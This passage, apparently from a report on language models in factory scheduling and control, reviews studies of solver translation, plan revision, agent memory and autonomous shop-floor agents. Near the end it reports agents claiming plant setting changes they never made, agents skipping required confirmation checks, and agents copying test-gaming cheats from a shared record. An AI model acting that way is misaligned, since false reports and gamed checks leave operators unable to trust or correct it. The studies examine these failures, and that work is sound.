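The wording also affected the results. Sharma and Sharma rewrote 470 of the problems without changing their content. In five models, changing only the order of the constraints altered the number of violations by more than random variation. GPT-5.5 was stable in that test, but when the researchers changed the order, names and phrasing together, its share of valid schedules fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. In a factory, two shift leaders could describe the same jobs differently, and only one of them might get a workable schedule.

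These figures probably understate what language models can do. Sharma and Sharma did not test extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. An older test suggests it makes a big difference. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 600 conversations about small projects with two people and three tasks. GPT-4.1 found the best plan in 10.2% of cases when it answered directly and in 57.7% when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 81.4%. These models are now old, and a factory has to schedule far more than three tasks in a shift.

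### When the model writes a problem for a solver

Sharma and Sharma also ran a smaller experiment on the second route. Nine of the models wrote code for a solver, using the same 470 reworded problems they had scheduled directly.

| Model | Valid schedules, written directly | Valid schedules, through solver code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8.9% | 20.6% |
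| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | 0.6% |

Three models did much better with a solver and six did worse. On the factory problems, GPT-5.4 went from 0% valid schedules to 100%. On one set of nurse rosters, the largest Qwen model fell from 60% to 8%. A solver helps only if the model has two separate skills, describing the problem correctly and writing code that runs.

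Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, measured the two skills separately. They used constraint programming, in which the user lists the unknowns, such as each job's start time, and the conditions they must meet. The solver then rules out impossible values and searches the rest. For instance, "An oven holds one batch at a time" becomes a condition that no two batches in the same oven may overlap in time.

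The test had six problems, including a bottling line where cleaning takes longer after some flavours than others and capping must start the moment filling ends, and an injection-moulding shop where eight machines share three operators. The last three problems came from automated warehouses, and the largest had more than 3,000 constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried every problem three times in each of three set-ups, for 162 attempts in total. A script counted as correct only if it ran without changes and matched the best result of a model written by experts. The researchers then fixed coding errors in the failed scripts, without changing the problem descriptions, to see how many of the descriptions had been right.

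| Set-up | Correct as written | Correct after repairing the code |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | 14.8% | 68.5% |
| One agent that can look up the solver's documentation | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| One agent describes the problem, another writes the code with the documentation | 59.3% | 77.8% |

The models were much better at describing problems than at writing code for this solver. On the four simpler problems, 97.2% of the descriptions were right, and the two-agent set-up produced a correct script in 80.6% of attempts. On the two hardest warehouse problems, only 44.4% and 14.8% of the descriptions were right. The two-agent set-up took about six minutes per attempt, compared with just over two for a single call.

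These results can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 55.9%. The problems were different, and Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues required the best known result, while Sharma and Sharma required only a valid schedule.

For oversight, how the scripts failed matters more than how often they failed. Of the 104 incorrect scripts, 89 crashed or produced unusable output, so nobody could have mistaken them for a plan. Another 14 found no schedule. Only one reported an impossibly good result, which means it had broken a rule. No script that ran as written returned a valid schedule worse than the reference.

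After the crashes were fixed, 129 scripts returned a result. 121 were correct, seven gave schedules that were worse than necessary, and one schedule was still impossible. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues recommend software that repairs its own code until it runs as a next step, but this could turn some obvious failures into plausible but inferior schedules. The researchers recognised the inferior schedules because they already knew the best result. A planner wouldn't know it, so the researchers also call for separate software to check each schedule against the constraints. This check would catch schedules that break a constraint, but not those that are slower than necessary.

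The solver route still has a large advantage for the person in charge. A finished schedule is a long list of start times, and nobody can tell from it whether the software put time or cost first. A formal description states the objective in one line and labels each constraint. Someone with the right training can review it before the solver runs, and the plant can reuse it the next day with new orders. The solver also always applies every rule exactly as written. This fits the division of labour that Henkel and colleagues favour.

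However, neither study tested a request like the bracket manager's. Sharma and Sharma asked for the shortest total completion time, or makespan, in their factory problems, and Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also stated each objective outright. A model that scores perfectly on both tests could still prioritize cost when the manager meant time.

### What happens to a goal after someone sets it

Even a correctly translated goal can cause trouble later, because most control systems don't keep the reason for a schedule or PLC settings once they are in place. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes three ways this causes problems.

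A goal is lost when only the settings chosen to meet it remain. For example, oven 2 is set to 185 degrees, but nobody can find out whether that protects the paint or saves electricity. Goals conflict silently when two agents pursue incompatible aims and neither has information about the other's, so the conflict appears only when the plant breaks a limit or misses a target. A goal is stale when the reason for it no longer applies, as when a customer cancels an urgent order but the scheduler keeps putting it first.

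People have usually dealt with these problems informally. Engineers settle conflicts when they set up the plant, and operators notice when the process no longer makes sense. Markaj and colleagues argue that this safeguard disappears as agents take over, and that older coordination methods don't replace it. In the Contract Net Protocol, for instance, a machine agent bids for a job without any record of why the job matters.

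The proposed remedy is a software layer between the people or agents who set goals and the systems that carry them out. It stores each goal as a record with four parts. The table shows how it might record the manager's request.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Possible entry for the urgent order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the plant should achieve | Finish the urgent order as early as possible |
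| Abstract solution | A general strategy, without technical details | Run it ahead of other orders |
| Requirements | Conditions that must hold | Cost of at most €1,000 |
| Context | The situation in which the goal applies | Until the order ships or the customer cancels it |

The record also notes where the goal came from. A language model fills in the record from ordinary sentences, but may use only terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in the plant and how they relate. The weak point is information the manager leaves out. The table lists €1,000, but the manager never mentioned a figure, so someone has to ask for one or the model has to make one up.

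### Catching a conflict before production starts

When someone registers a new goal, the software compares it with every active goal. It reports a conflict if two goals involve the same resource at the same time and have incompatible conditions. In the prototype, a language model only translates the sentences. Conventional Python code compares the goals, so the same two records always give the same result.

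Markaj and colleagues demonstrated this with two agents. The production scheduler's goal was to run a hot batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that would draw about 92% of the plant's peak load. The energy manager's goal was to keep the total load below 80% of peak from 13:00 to 17:00. Claude Opus 4.8 turned the sentences stating these goals into records. When the second goal arrived, the software found that the batch would exceed the cap by 12 percentage points for two hours, and classed the conflict as severe. It explained the problem in plain language and suggested delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its power use. In a simulation, the batch exceeded the cap without this check, and delaying it kept the load within the cap.

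The software only gives advice, and a person or the agent that owns the goal decides whether to accept it. This is sensible because finding a conflict doesn't settle which goal should take priority. If the hot batch is the urgent order, waiting until 17:00 may be the worst option. The decision also depends on what happens if the plant exceeds the 80% limit. If that could trip the main breaker, the limit is a hard constraint and the batch has to wait. If it only raises the electricity bill, the manager can compare the extra cost with the value of finishing three hours earlier.

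The demonstration is very limited evidence. It covers one scenario with a simulated plant and no connection to a real PLC. Both goals contained exact times and percentages, which makes them easy to compare. "Without running up costs" contains no number, so the same check couldn't be applied to it. Markaj and colleagues also saved the model's translation of the two sentences so that others could reproduce the result. This is good practice, but the saved translation can't show how often the model would translate such sentences correctly.

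The demonstration did not include a harder case, such as two batches that each draw 45% of peak load and break the cap only when they run together. A check that compares goals in pairs could miss this, depending on how it adds up the load. The demonstration also did not include a stale goal. People can update, replace or retire a goal, and the context field could in principle link it to an order in the MES, so that cancelling the order would also end the goal. Without such a link, someone has to remember to delete the goal.

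Another planned feature would work in the opposite direction, inferring an agent's goal from its actions and comparing that with the goal on record. This could help with agents that satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, but the prototype doesn't include it.

The most important gap is that no operator confirms the translation when the software finds no conflict. Suppose the model records the energy cap as 13:00 to 15:00 instead of 13:00 to 17:00, and the hot batch starts at 15:00. The two records no longer overlap, so the software finds no conflict, and the plant exceeds a limit that the energy manager stated correctly. Markaj and colleagues list a confirmation step as future work.

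For a time window or a percentage, a read-back like the one for machine settings would be enough. But a manager is unlikely to spot a mistake in "cost weight 0.6, time weight 0.4", so it would be more useful to show the resulting time and cost next to the closest alternative: "8 hours for €1,200. Allowing 10 hours would save €300. Go ahead?"

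## Revising a plan the machine has made

A plan that fits its goal may still need changing an hour later. An operator goes home sick, the paint arrives late, or the planner knows that one customer will tolerate a delay and another won't. The planner then has to correct the schedule, and a language model can help by turning the correction into a change that the scheduling software can use.

The table shows the main kinds of correction in the bracket plant.

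| Correction | What the planner might write | What the software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | "Oven 1 is down until 10" | Adds a hard constraint that no batch may use oven 1 before 10:00 |
| Fix part of the plan | "Leave the 9 o'clock batch where it is" | Locks that batch's oven and start time |
| Change the objective | "Save energy first, then time" | Ranks energy use above makespan |
| Ask a what-if question | "What if the paint only comes at noon?" | Calculates a second plan from a copy of the data and leaves the current plan alone |
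| Reject the plan | "No, keep the old one" | Discards the new plan |

If an operator rejects a plan without saying why, rerunning the same calculation on the same data will probably produce a similar plan, so the software has to ask what was wrong. The answer usually amounts to a new rule, a fixed batch or a different objective.

### Commitments and freeze horizons

A commitment is a part of an existing plan that a person has fixed and that replanning must leave unchanged. Planners need commitments because people act on a schedule before the machines do. For example, by 8:45 someone has mixed the paint for the 9 o'clock batch and hung the brackets on their racks. Moving the batch to the afternoon might save four minutes of oven time but waste that work.

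Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, describe a scheduling system from the German company Qunevo that treats commitments as hard constraints. A planner can fix a job's start time and its machine separately, so a batch tied to oven 2 can still start later. The planner can also fix the order of two jobs on a machine and choose whether other jobs may run between them.

A freeze horizon creates many commitments at once. The software selects every job scheduled to start before a cutoff time in the current plan and protects its machine assignment, its start time or both. Each machine can have its own cutoff, which helps if the paint line needs a day's notice and the ovens need ten minutes. New work can still go into a gap before the cutoff. Jobs already running keep their machine and original start time in any case.

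Other systems protect the existing plan less strictly. *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) applies a penalty for moving work in progress and stops rearranging jobs when the penalty exceeds the expected gain. *DScheLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model trained to rewrite the schedule after a minor disruption and to prepare the problem for a solver after a larger one. The model is instructed to move only the affected jobs "whenever possible".

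Penalties and instructions both allow exceptions, so a hard constraint is safer once people have started preparing a job. But hard constraints can leave the software without any valid plan. If oven 2 breaks down at 8:50, no schedule can keep the 9 o'clock batch there, and someone has to remove the constraint.

### Eight requests to a synthetic factory

Grumbach and Görlitz tested whether a language model can make such corrections reliably. GPT-6-astra translated each request into changes to the planning data, called APEX's tools and explained the result. Conventional algorithms calculated and checked the schedules.

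The factory was invented and had six jobs with two steps each. The first step could run on machine M1 or M2 and the second on M3 or M4, with different processing times. A step cost four units on M1 or M3 and one unit on M2 or M4, however long it took. The starting plan finished in 4,800 seconds (80 minutes), with no late jobs and a total cost of 30 units.

The researchers gave the agent eight requests, three times each, always in a fresh session. To pass, the agent had to make the intended change, leave unrelated data and the original plan untouched, produce a valid schedule and provide any requested comparison. A separate deterministic program checked these conditions using the saved files and the log of the agent's actions. All 24 sessions passed. The median session took 44.5 seconds, of which the search for a schedule took less than 0.02 seconds.

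| Kind of correction | Request | Makespan (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting plan | 4,800 | 30 |
| Rule | M1 is unavailable for the first 2,400 seconds | 6,300 | 30 |
| Rule | Job 3's second step must fall between 7,200 and 10,800 seconds | 9,300 | 30 |
| Commitment | Job 2's first step starts on M2 at exactly 3,600 seconds | 8,400 | 30 |
| Commitment | Freeze every step that starts before 1,800 seconds | 4,800 | 30 |
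| Objective | Least lateness first, then makespan | 4,800 | 30 |
| Objective | Lowest cost first, then makespan | 9,000 | 12 |
| What-if | M3 is unavailable for the first 3,600 seconds | 5,700 | 27 |
| What-if | Job 6 is due earlier and has higher priority | 4,800 | 30 |

Ranking cost first cut the plan's cost from 30 to 12 but nearly doubled its makespan. All 12 steps went to the cheap machines, M2 and M4, leaving M1 and M3 idle. M2 needs 8,100 seconds for the first steps of all six jobs, and the last job then needs at least 900 seconds on M4, so no plan with a cost of 12 can finish in less than 9,000 seconds.

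The ranking also hides compromises that a planner might prefer. If job 5 uses M1 for its first step, the cost rises to 15 and the factory can finish in 8,100 seconds. If job 3 also uses M3 for its second step, the cost rises to 18 and the factory can finish in 7,200 seconds.

The request about job 6 shows a different problem. The agent moved the job's due time to 2,400 seconds and raised its priority from one to five. It correctly reported that the makespan stayed the same. But the job still finished at 4,800 seconds, 2,400 seconds late, even though its two steps take only 1,800 seconds on the fastest machines. The software was still minimising makespan, so the new due time and priority did not affect the plan. A planner who wanted job 6 sooner would also have had to change the objective or make the due time a hard deadline.

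### Valid plans that are slower than necessary

Two of the plans that passed were much longer than necessary. Job 2's first step takes 1,200 seconds on M2, so if it starts at 3,600 seconds, it ends at 4,800. The second step takes at least another 900 seconds, so the job can finish at 5,700 at the earliest. The other five jobs fit around these two steps, so a plan of 5,700 seconds exists, but APEX returned one of 8,400. For the rule about job 3, APEX returned a plan of 9,300 seconds, although one of 8,400 exists.

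The likely cause is that APEX adds each step after the work already placed on a machine and doesn't go back to fill earlier gaps. Grumbach and Görlitz acknowledge that their method can miss feasible plans. APEX also tried only 64 candidate schedules in each session, while their separate benchmark on 69 public scheduling problems allowed 1,000. In that benchmark, APEX's best combinations of search methods found better schedules overall than four established algorithms but took far longer.

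The checking program tested only whether schedules were valid, so both plans passed. But in the comparison with the old plan, fixing one start time appears to add 3,600 seconds to the makespan, when it need add only 900. A planner who trusted the comparison might give up a sensible commitment. Some solvers can also calculate a lower bound, a makespan that no valid plan can beat. Showing "8,400 seconds; no plan can take less than 5,700" would warn the planner that the search may have missed a shorter plan.

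Grumbach and Görlitz acknowledge other limits of the study. The eight requests were precise, and the researchers knew them when they prepared the agent's instructions. The study included no conflicting requests and no human planners. The three repetitions show that the agent was consistent on these eight requests, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle an ambiguous request such as "go easy on M1 this morning", which could mean a ban, a limit or a mild preference.

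### What-if questions from real planners

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft has used a similar method with real planners. Optimization software plans which servers to send to which data centres, and planners review the plan. To find out why the software had chosen a certain delivery date, they used to ask engineers and often waited days for an answer.

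Planners can now type a question, such as what it would cost to deliver an order a week earlier. A language model turns the question into a small change to the mathematical model, and the solver calculates a second plan, used only for comparison. With GPT-4, the system answered about 90% of questions correctly, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that it cut the time planners spent investigating plans by about 23%. The interface lists the types of question it supports.

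A what-if question is a safe place to start, because the current plan stays the same even if the system misinterprets the question. The resulting answer can still mislead the planner into making a bad change afterwards, so it should state the assumption tested, for example "M3 unavailable from 0 to 3,600 seconds".

A comparison of schedules also needs to show more than a total, since two schedules can have the same makespan but put every batch in a different oven. Planners would want to see which jobs moved, which orders became late and whether any protected work changed.

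### Explanations that software can check

Planners also ask why the software left something out of the plan. If a language model answers freely, it can invent a plausible reason unrelated to the calculation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to translate the question and the answer, while planning software works out the answer.

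Suppose the bracket planner wants to finish the urgent order by noon, service oven 2 in the morning and complete a regular order by evening. Only oven 2 is free before noon, so the software finds no plan that meets all three goals. It then looks for a minimal unsolvable subset, a group of goals that cannot all be met together, but where dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Here the subset is the urgent order and the oven service.

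The software also calculates minimal correction sets. Each is a set of goals that the planner could drop to make the rest possible, with none dropped unnecessarily. Here the planner can give up either the noon deadline or the morning service. The language model turns this into "To finish the urgent order by noon, you would have to postpone the service." The software can also prove that dropping the regular order wouldn't help.

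APEX's search can't prove that no plan exists, because a failed search may have missed a valid one. Its message to the planner should therefore be "no plan found". A language model that rewords this as "impossible" misstates the search result.

People may also need help asking questions about a plan. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the researchers added a feature that suggests questions about the current plan.

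In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) tested checkable explanations with 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. The employees had to repair schedules for field workers. The tool, which does not use a language model, checks whether moving one job to another worker, or swapping two jobs, would improve the schedule. It also checks fixed decisions, which require or forbid assigning a particular worker to a particular job. Each suggestion refers to a specific change, so software can test it against the schedule.

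Each participant solved half of the problems by hand and half with the tool. Accuracy was 54% by hand and 74% with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. The accuracy figures probably overstate the tool's advantage somewhat, because Leigh and colleagues used the tool's own checks to decide whether a schedule was correct.

The tool also misled people. In one problem, a job needed two pieces of equipment that were with different workers. The solution was to move the equipment, but the tool kept suggesting moving the job. Only 29% of respondents solved this problem, and those with the tool did worse than those without it. Even a true statement about one move can distract people from a better change that the tool doesn't evaluate.

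Neither study shows how well planners revise schedules through a language model. Microsoft's planners used a language model mostly to investigate plans, and Terranova's employees revised schedules without one. The review *Marrying math and mind* (2025) finds that research on production planning has focused on designing sophisticated algorithms, which may help explain the lack of evidence.

### Approving one plan or changing all future plans

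Grumbach and Görlitz distinguish between approving a particular plan for production and approving a change to the constraints, objectives or decision logic behind future plans. The same sentence from a user can lead to either kind of approval.

On a quiet Tuesday, for example, the bracket planner writes "save energy first". The software produces a slower, cheaper schedule, which the planner checks and releases. If the software has also saved the new ranking as its default, it will put energy first again on Friday, when an urgent order is due, even though nobody has considered how that ranking would affect Friday's schedule.

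Grumbach and Görlitz propose that an authorised planner approve a specific version of a plan before its release, and that software confirm that the plant's situation hasn't changed in the meantime. Changes to the rules would require technical tests and a review by a production expert, who would look at the effects in several representative situations. The plant would also keep a record of versions so that it could restore an earlier one. Grumbach and Görlitz have not yet tried either process in industrial operation.

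The second kind of approval becomes more important as agents become able to write new rules. In another experiment, Grumbach and Görlitz asked GPT-6-astra to program a new objective, which penalised long delays much more than short ones, and a new hard constraint, which balanced a workload score between machines. Six of seven attempts produced a finished program that passed the tests, and the seventh ran out of time. Technical tests can confirm that a program follows its specification, but a production expert still has to judge whether the plant should adopt the rule.

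### How a remark becomes a standing rule

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can change its future behaviour without anyone altering the scheduling model. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models do routine programming chores and write notes for later. When a user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. When a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, 69% to 94% of the notes, depending on the model, recorded this as a standing rule.

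The researchers then gave the models the notes in simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With notes about confirmation, they skipped it in 35% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and type of task. They still skipped it in 10% to 60% of cases when given the original conversation instead of a note, so precise wording alone doesn't solve the problem.

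Agents can also mistake their own suggestions for instructions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, paired cases in which a user had accepted an agent's proposal with cases in which the user had ignored it. The agent should act in the first case and ask in the second. Across four language models and six ways of handling memory, no combination got both cases right in more than 23% of pairs. In a plant, an agent might ask "Shall I always put urgent orders on oven 2?", get no reply because the planner is on the phone, and put all urgent orders on oven 2 from then on.

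Recording whether the user had agreed raised one model's score from 7% to 41%. These experiments used personal assistants, and Liang and colleagues' tasks came from programming and everyday life, so the rates in a factory could differ. Either way, the software should treat a correction as applying to one plan unless an authorised person explicitly makes it permanent.

### Learning from overrides

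Repeated overrides can cause a planning system to fail. *To digitalize or not?* (Eriksson, Carlsson and Olsson, 2022) reports on 17 interviews at a Swedish manufacturer in the energy sector that had introduced planning software. The software updated its plan once a day, but conditions on the factory floor changed by the hour. Employees didn't trust the plan and constantly overrode it. The company eventually removed the software and went back to moving jobs by hand on a physical board.

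Some of these overrides may well have been right, since the plan relied on old data. Others probably did harm. According to Eriksson and colleagues, employees had a limited understanding of how moving an order forward affected the rest of production, for example by causing delays and rework. Interviews can't show how many overrides belonged to each group.

Recording why a planner corrected the machine's plan would help a company decide what, if anything, to change in the system. "The material hasn't arrived" points to stale data, which a faster connection to the manufacturing execution system (MES) could fix. "This oven always overheats with thick brackets" suggests a missing constraint. "The customer rang again" may justify one exception, but a lasting rule based on it would reward whichever customer complains most. A language interface could collect these reasons with little extra effort,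 because the planner can state the reason in the same sentence as the correction.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for programming agents that turns some corrections into lasting rules. The system first decides whether a correction should persist and where it applies. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and it keeps a rule inactive if the rule's meaning or scope is unclear. The user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules, and later feedback can revise those rules.

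Where possible, the system also prepares a check of whether the agent followed the rule. In a test with six models, agents met 55.0% of users' preferences when given all the rules as plain text, and 70.1% when relevant rules had a defined scope and a check. The test covered only 29 preferences, but it suggests that storing feedback does not ensure that an agent follows it.

A scheduling solver enforces a constraint even when it is too broad. If an oven is overheating, for example, the plant could show the planner a proposed rule before saving it: "Thick brackets will not use oven 1 until its repair on 14 March. Last month, this rule would have delayed three orders." The planner could then save the rule, narrow it or apply it only to today's plan.

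## What agents do when they run production themselves

A planner who revises a schedule still decides whether to release it, but agents can also act without human approval. They choose an action, carry it out and move on to the next, and people learn what the agents did from a screen or a report.

Commercial products are only beginning to let agents run production themselves. Sight Machine (2026), an industrial software company, says its agents first recommend settings, and that manufacturers can later let them control specific settings directly. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes planned agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while plant staff keep control of critical decisions. Researchers have gone further in *A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (Zhao,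 Tang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes machine agents that negotiate over each workpiece and can take a product through its whole processing cycle "without human interference".

### Three ways to organise the agents

Köhle and colleagues simulated a six-module factory, which gives some idea of how agents cope on their own. It copies a small demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. A hexagonal conveyor belt connects a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection station, a recycling station that removes the blocks from rejected plates, and a delivery station.

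The researchers compared three designs. In the orchestrator design, a central agent runs the belt and gives instructions to six specialist agents, one per module. The peer-to-peer design has no central agent, so the six module agents message each other and pass plates along the belt. In the monolithic design, a single agent controls everything.

In all three, conventional software gives the model each plate's location and the last inspection result before each step. It also hides functions that make no physical sense at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that is still on the belt. The agents fill the order without asking for approval, but they must call an operator to refill an empty block magazine.

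Each design attempted nine tasks ten times. Six were ordinary orders of increasing difficulty, and three contained a fault that no message announced.

| Task | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: single orders, including one with an empty magazine and one with a defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: every block in the first assembly module is defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
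| 8: the first assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: one belt segment reports success but doesn't move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean of all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Of the 270 runs, 24 failed, 23 of them in tasks 7 to 9. The agents were reliable as long as the machines' reports matched what the machines actually did.

No design was best throughout, and the ranking depends heavily on which faults the test includes. Without task 7, the orchestrator would have come first with 95%. The single agent was fastest, averaging 163 seconds per task, compared with 279 for the orchestrator and 353 for the peer-to-peer agents.

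The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model that the researchers compressed to run on one workstation graphics card. The strongest current models would probably improve on these rates. But the job would be harder in a real plant, which has sensor noise and network delays that the simulation left out.

### Faults that no message reports

Conventional production software handles a fault only if an engineer anticipated it. The agents had no instructions for the faults in tasks 7 to 9 but worked around many of them.

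In all ten runs of task 9, the orchestrator avoided the blocked segment by sending the plate the other way around the hexagon. It had a view of the whole belt and little else to do. The single agent had to handle routing, assembly and inspection together, and it got stuck retrying in six runs. The peer-to-peer agents failed in half of their runs because information about the blockage had to pass through several agents, none of which could replan the whole route.

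Task 7 reversed the result. The single agent switched to the other assembly module in all ten runs. Its written reasoning in one run included "maybe I should try the other assembly module", which is closer to a guess than a diagnosis, but the switch worked. The orchestrator kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection. Eight of its runs failed, timing out after about 1,050 seconds on average, although the same order took 70 seconds when the blocks were good. The two successful runs needed 258 and 292 tool calls for an order that requires 18.

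Köhle and colleagues estimate that such a loop costs about $0.26 in simulation, at a cloud provider's prices. On a real line, it would also waste production time and wear out the machines. In the bracket plant, an agent that kept stripping and repainting rejected brackets could use up a drum of contaminated paint before anyone noticed that the paint was the problem.

The table shows what a supervisor would have had to go on in each case.

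| Fault | What the status messages show | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Defective blocks (task 7) | Every module is working and every insertion succeeds | Inspection rejects plate after plate, and no order leaves the factory |
| Assembly module places nothing (task 8) | Five successful insertions | Inspection rejects the plate |
| Blocked belt segment (task 9) | A successful move | The plate is still in the same place |

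In task 7, a supervisor watching for alarms would have seen a busy factory. A simple count of finished orders would have been more useful, because it would have stayed at zero for 17 minutes.

The successful runs can also leave a fault unnoticed. When the orchestrator bypasses the blocked segment, the order arrives after four and a half minutes on average and the supervisor sees a completed delivery, but the belt is still broken. The modules have a function for requesting a refill but none for reporting a fault, so maintenance staff would have no reason to look at the belt. A plant that lets agents work around faults needs them to report every detour, even when the delivery succeeds.

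Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents instead write a production program, test it in the simulation and give it to an engineer to approve. This would restore human approval, but the finished program would again handle only faults that someone had foreseen.

### Why status messages are not enough

A "success" message usually means that a controller has finished its routine. Checking whether the block is on the plate requires a separate measurement.

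Köhle and colleagues tested the value of such measurements by withholding the factory's current state from the single agent, which then had to infer where everything was from its own past actions. Its mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its rate for the blocked belt fell from 40% to 20%. The second drop is only two runs, but it is plausible because an agent that relies on its own record can't distinguish a stuck plate from a mistake in the record. The simulation supplied the plate's position directly, whereas a real belt would need sensors, which can also fail.

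In a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, agents monitored a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill while a humidity sensor gradually drifted, according to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor"). None of the tested models identified the fault, and the timber was damaged without any alarm sounding. Each reading from a slowly drifting sensor looks normal on its own, so an agent probably needs something to compare the readings with, such as a second sensor or the weight of the timber. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, a second source did contradict the false message.

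The agent's reports can also be false. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change settings on a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. The agents had to bring the temperature or humidity into a target range, and they succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. In at least four runs, however, they reported changes they had never made. In one, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. It saw twice that the setting hadn't changed and blamed the plant.

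Here the machine's data were right and the agent's report was wrong, which is the reverse of a silent fault. How often this happens seems to depend on the model and on how regularly it reads the plant's data. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence the agent had just received. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data every time before it answered, the range was 4% to 19%.

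*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes the same pattern in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The language model sometimes turned an error into a fluent, plausible report. People who looked at the output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated tests and health checks kept passing during most of them. This supports having someone inspect the brackets in a factory.

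### Different behaviour on repeated runs

An agent can respond differently to the same situation because a language model generates its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. Köhle and colleagues set it above zero so that agents would try different ways out of a fault. The peer-to-peer agents started task 9 from the same situation ten times and solved it five times.

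Randomness can get an agent out of a dead end, but it makes testing less informative. An agent that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of passing ten trials in a row (0.75^10). In the bracket plant, the agent might move the batch when it finds a cold oven during acceptance testing, but a month later handle the same fault by restarting the oven until the paint has dried unevenly.

The problem grows when the model also determines what machines may do. *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration* (Lim and Kovalenko, 2025) describes a controller that finds a replacement when a machine breaks down. A language model sets the weights for factors such as throughput and breakdown rate, and it can extend a machine's role beyond its original configuration, for example by giving a robot a longer reach. Conventional software checks the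 result against fixed limits. Lim and Kovalenko acknowledge that the model's output can be inconsistent, so after two identical breakdowns the controller could assign the same work to different robots, both within the limits. An operator who had learned where a robot normally moves could be surprised by where it moves next.

### How errors and cheating spread between agents

Agents that work together treat each other's messages and records as facts about the plant. If an inspection agent wrongly reports that oven 1 is free, the scheduling agent books a batch there and the transport agent delivers the brackets, both acting correctly on the information they had. Missing messages can cause similar problems. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) sketches an industrial case in which nobody consults the agent that monitors heat, and a second channel repeats an instruction to restart the machine.

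Adding another agent as a reviewer doesn't necessarily help, since it may make the same mistakes. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this in a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios. The plant stopped 18 times with no agent, 13 times when a small model acted without review, and 15 times when the same model reviewed those actions.

Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all on programming problems, not factory work. Each problem came with automatic tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents cheated by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong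 answer the test expected.

Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The "accepted" label explains part of this, because agents seem to have treated it as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when they also read that an audit had reversed the decision. The rest probably comes from the example itself, which shows a method that passes. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

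Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, and 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Cheating also depended on the type of problem. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second.

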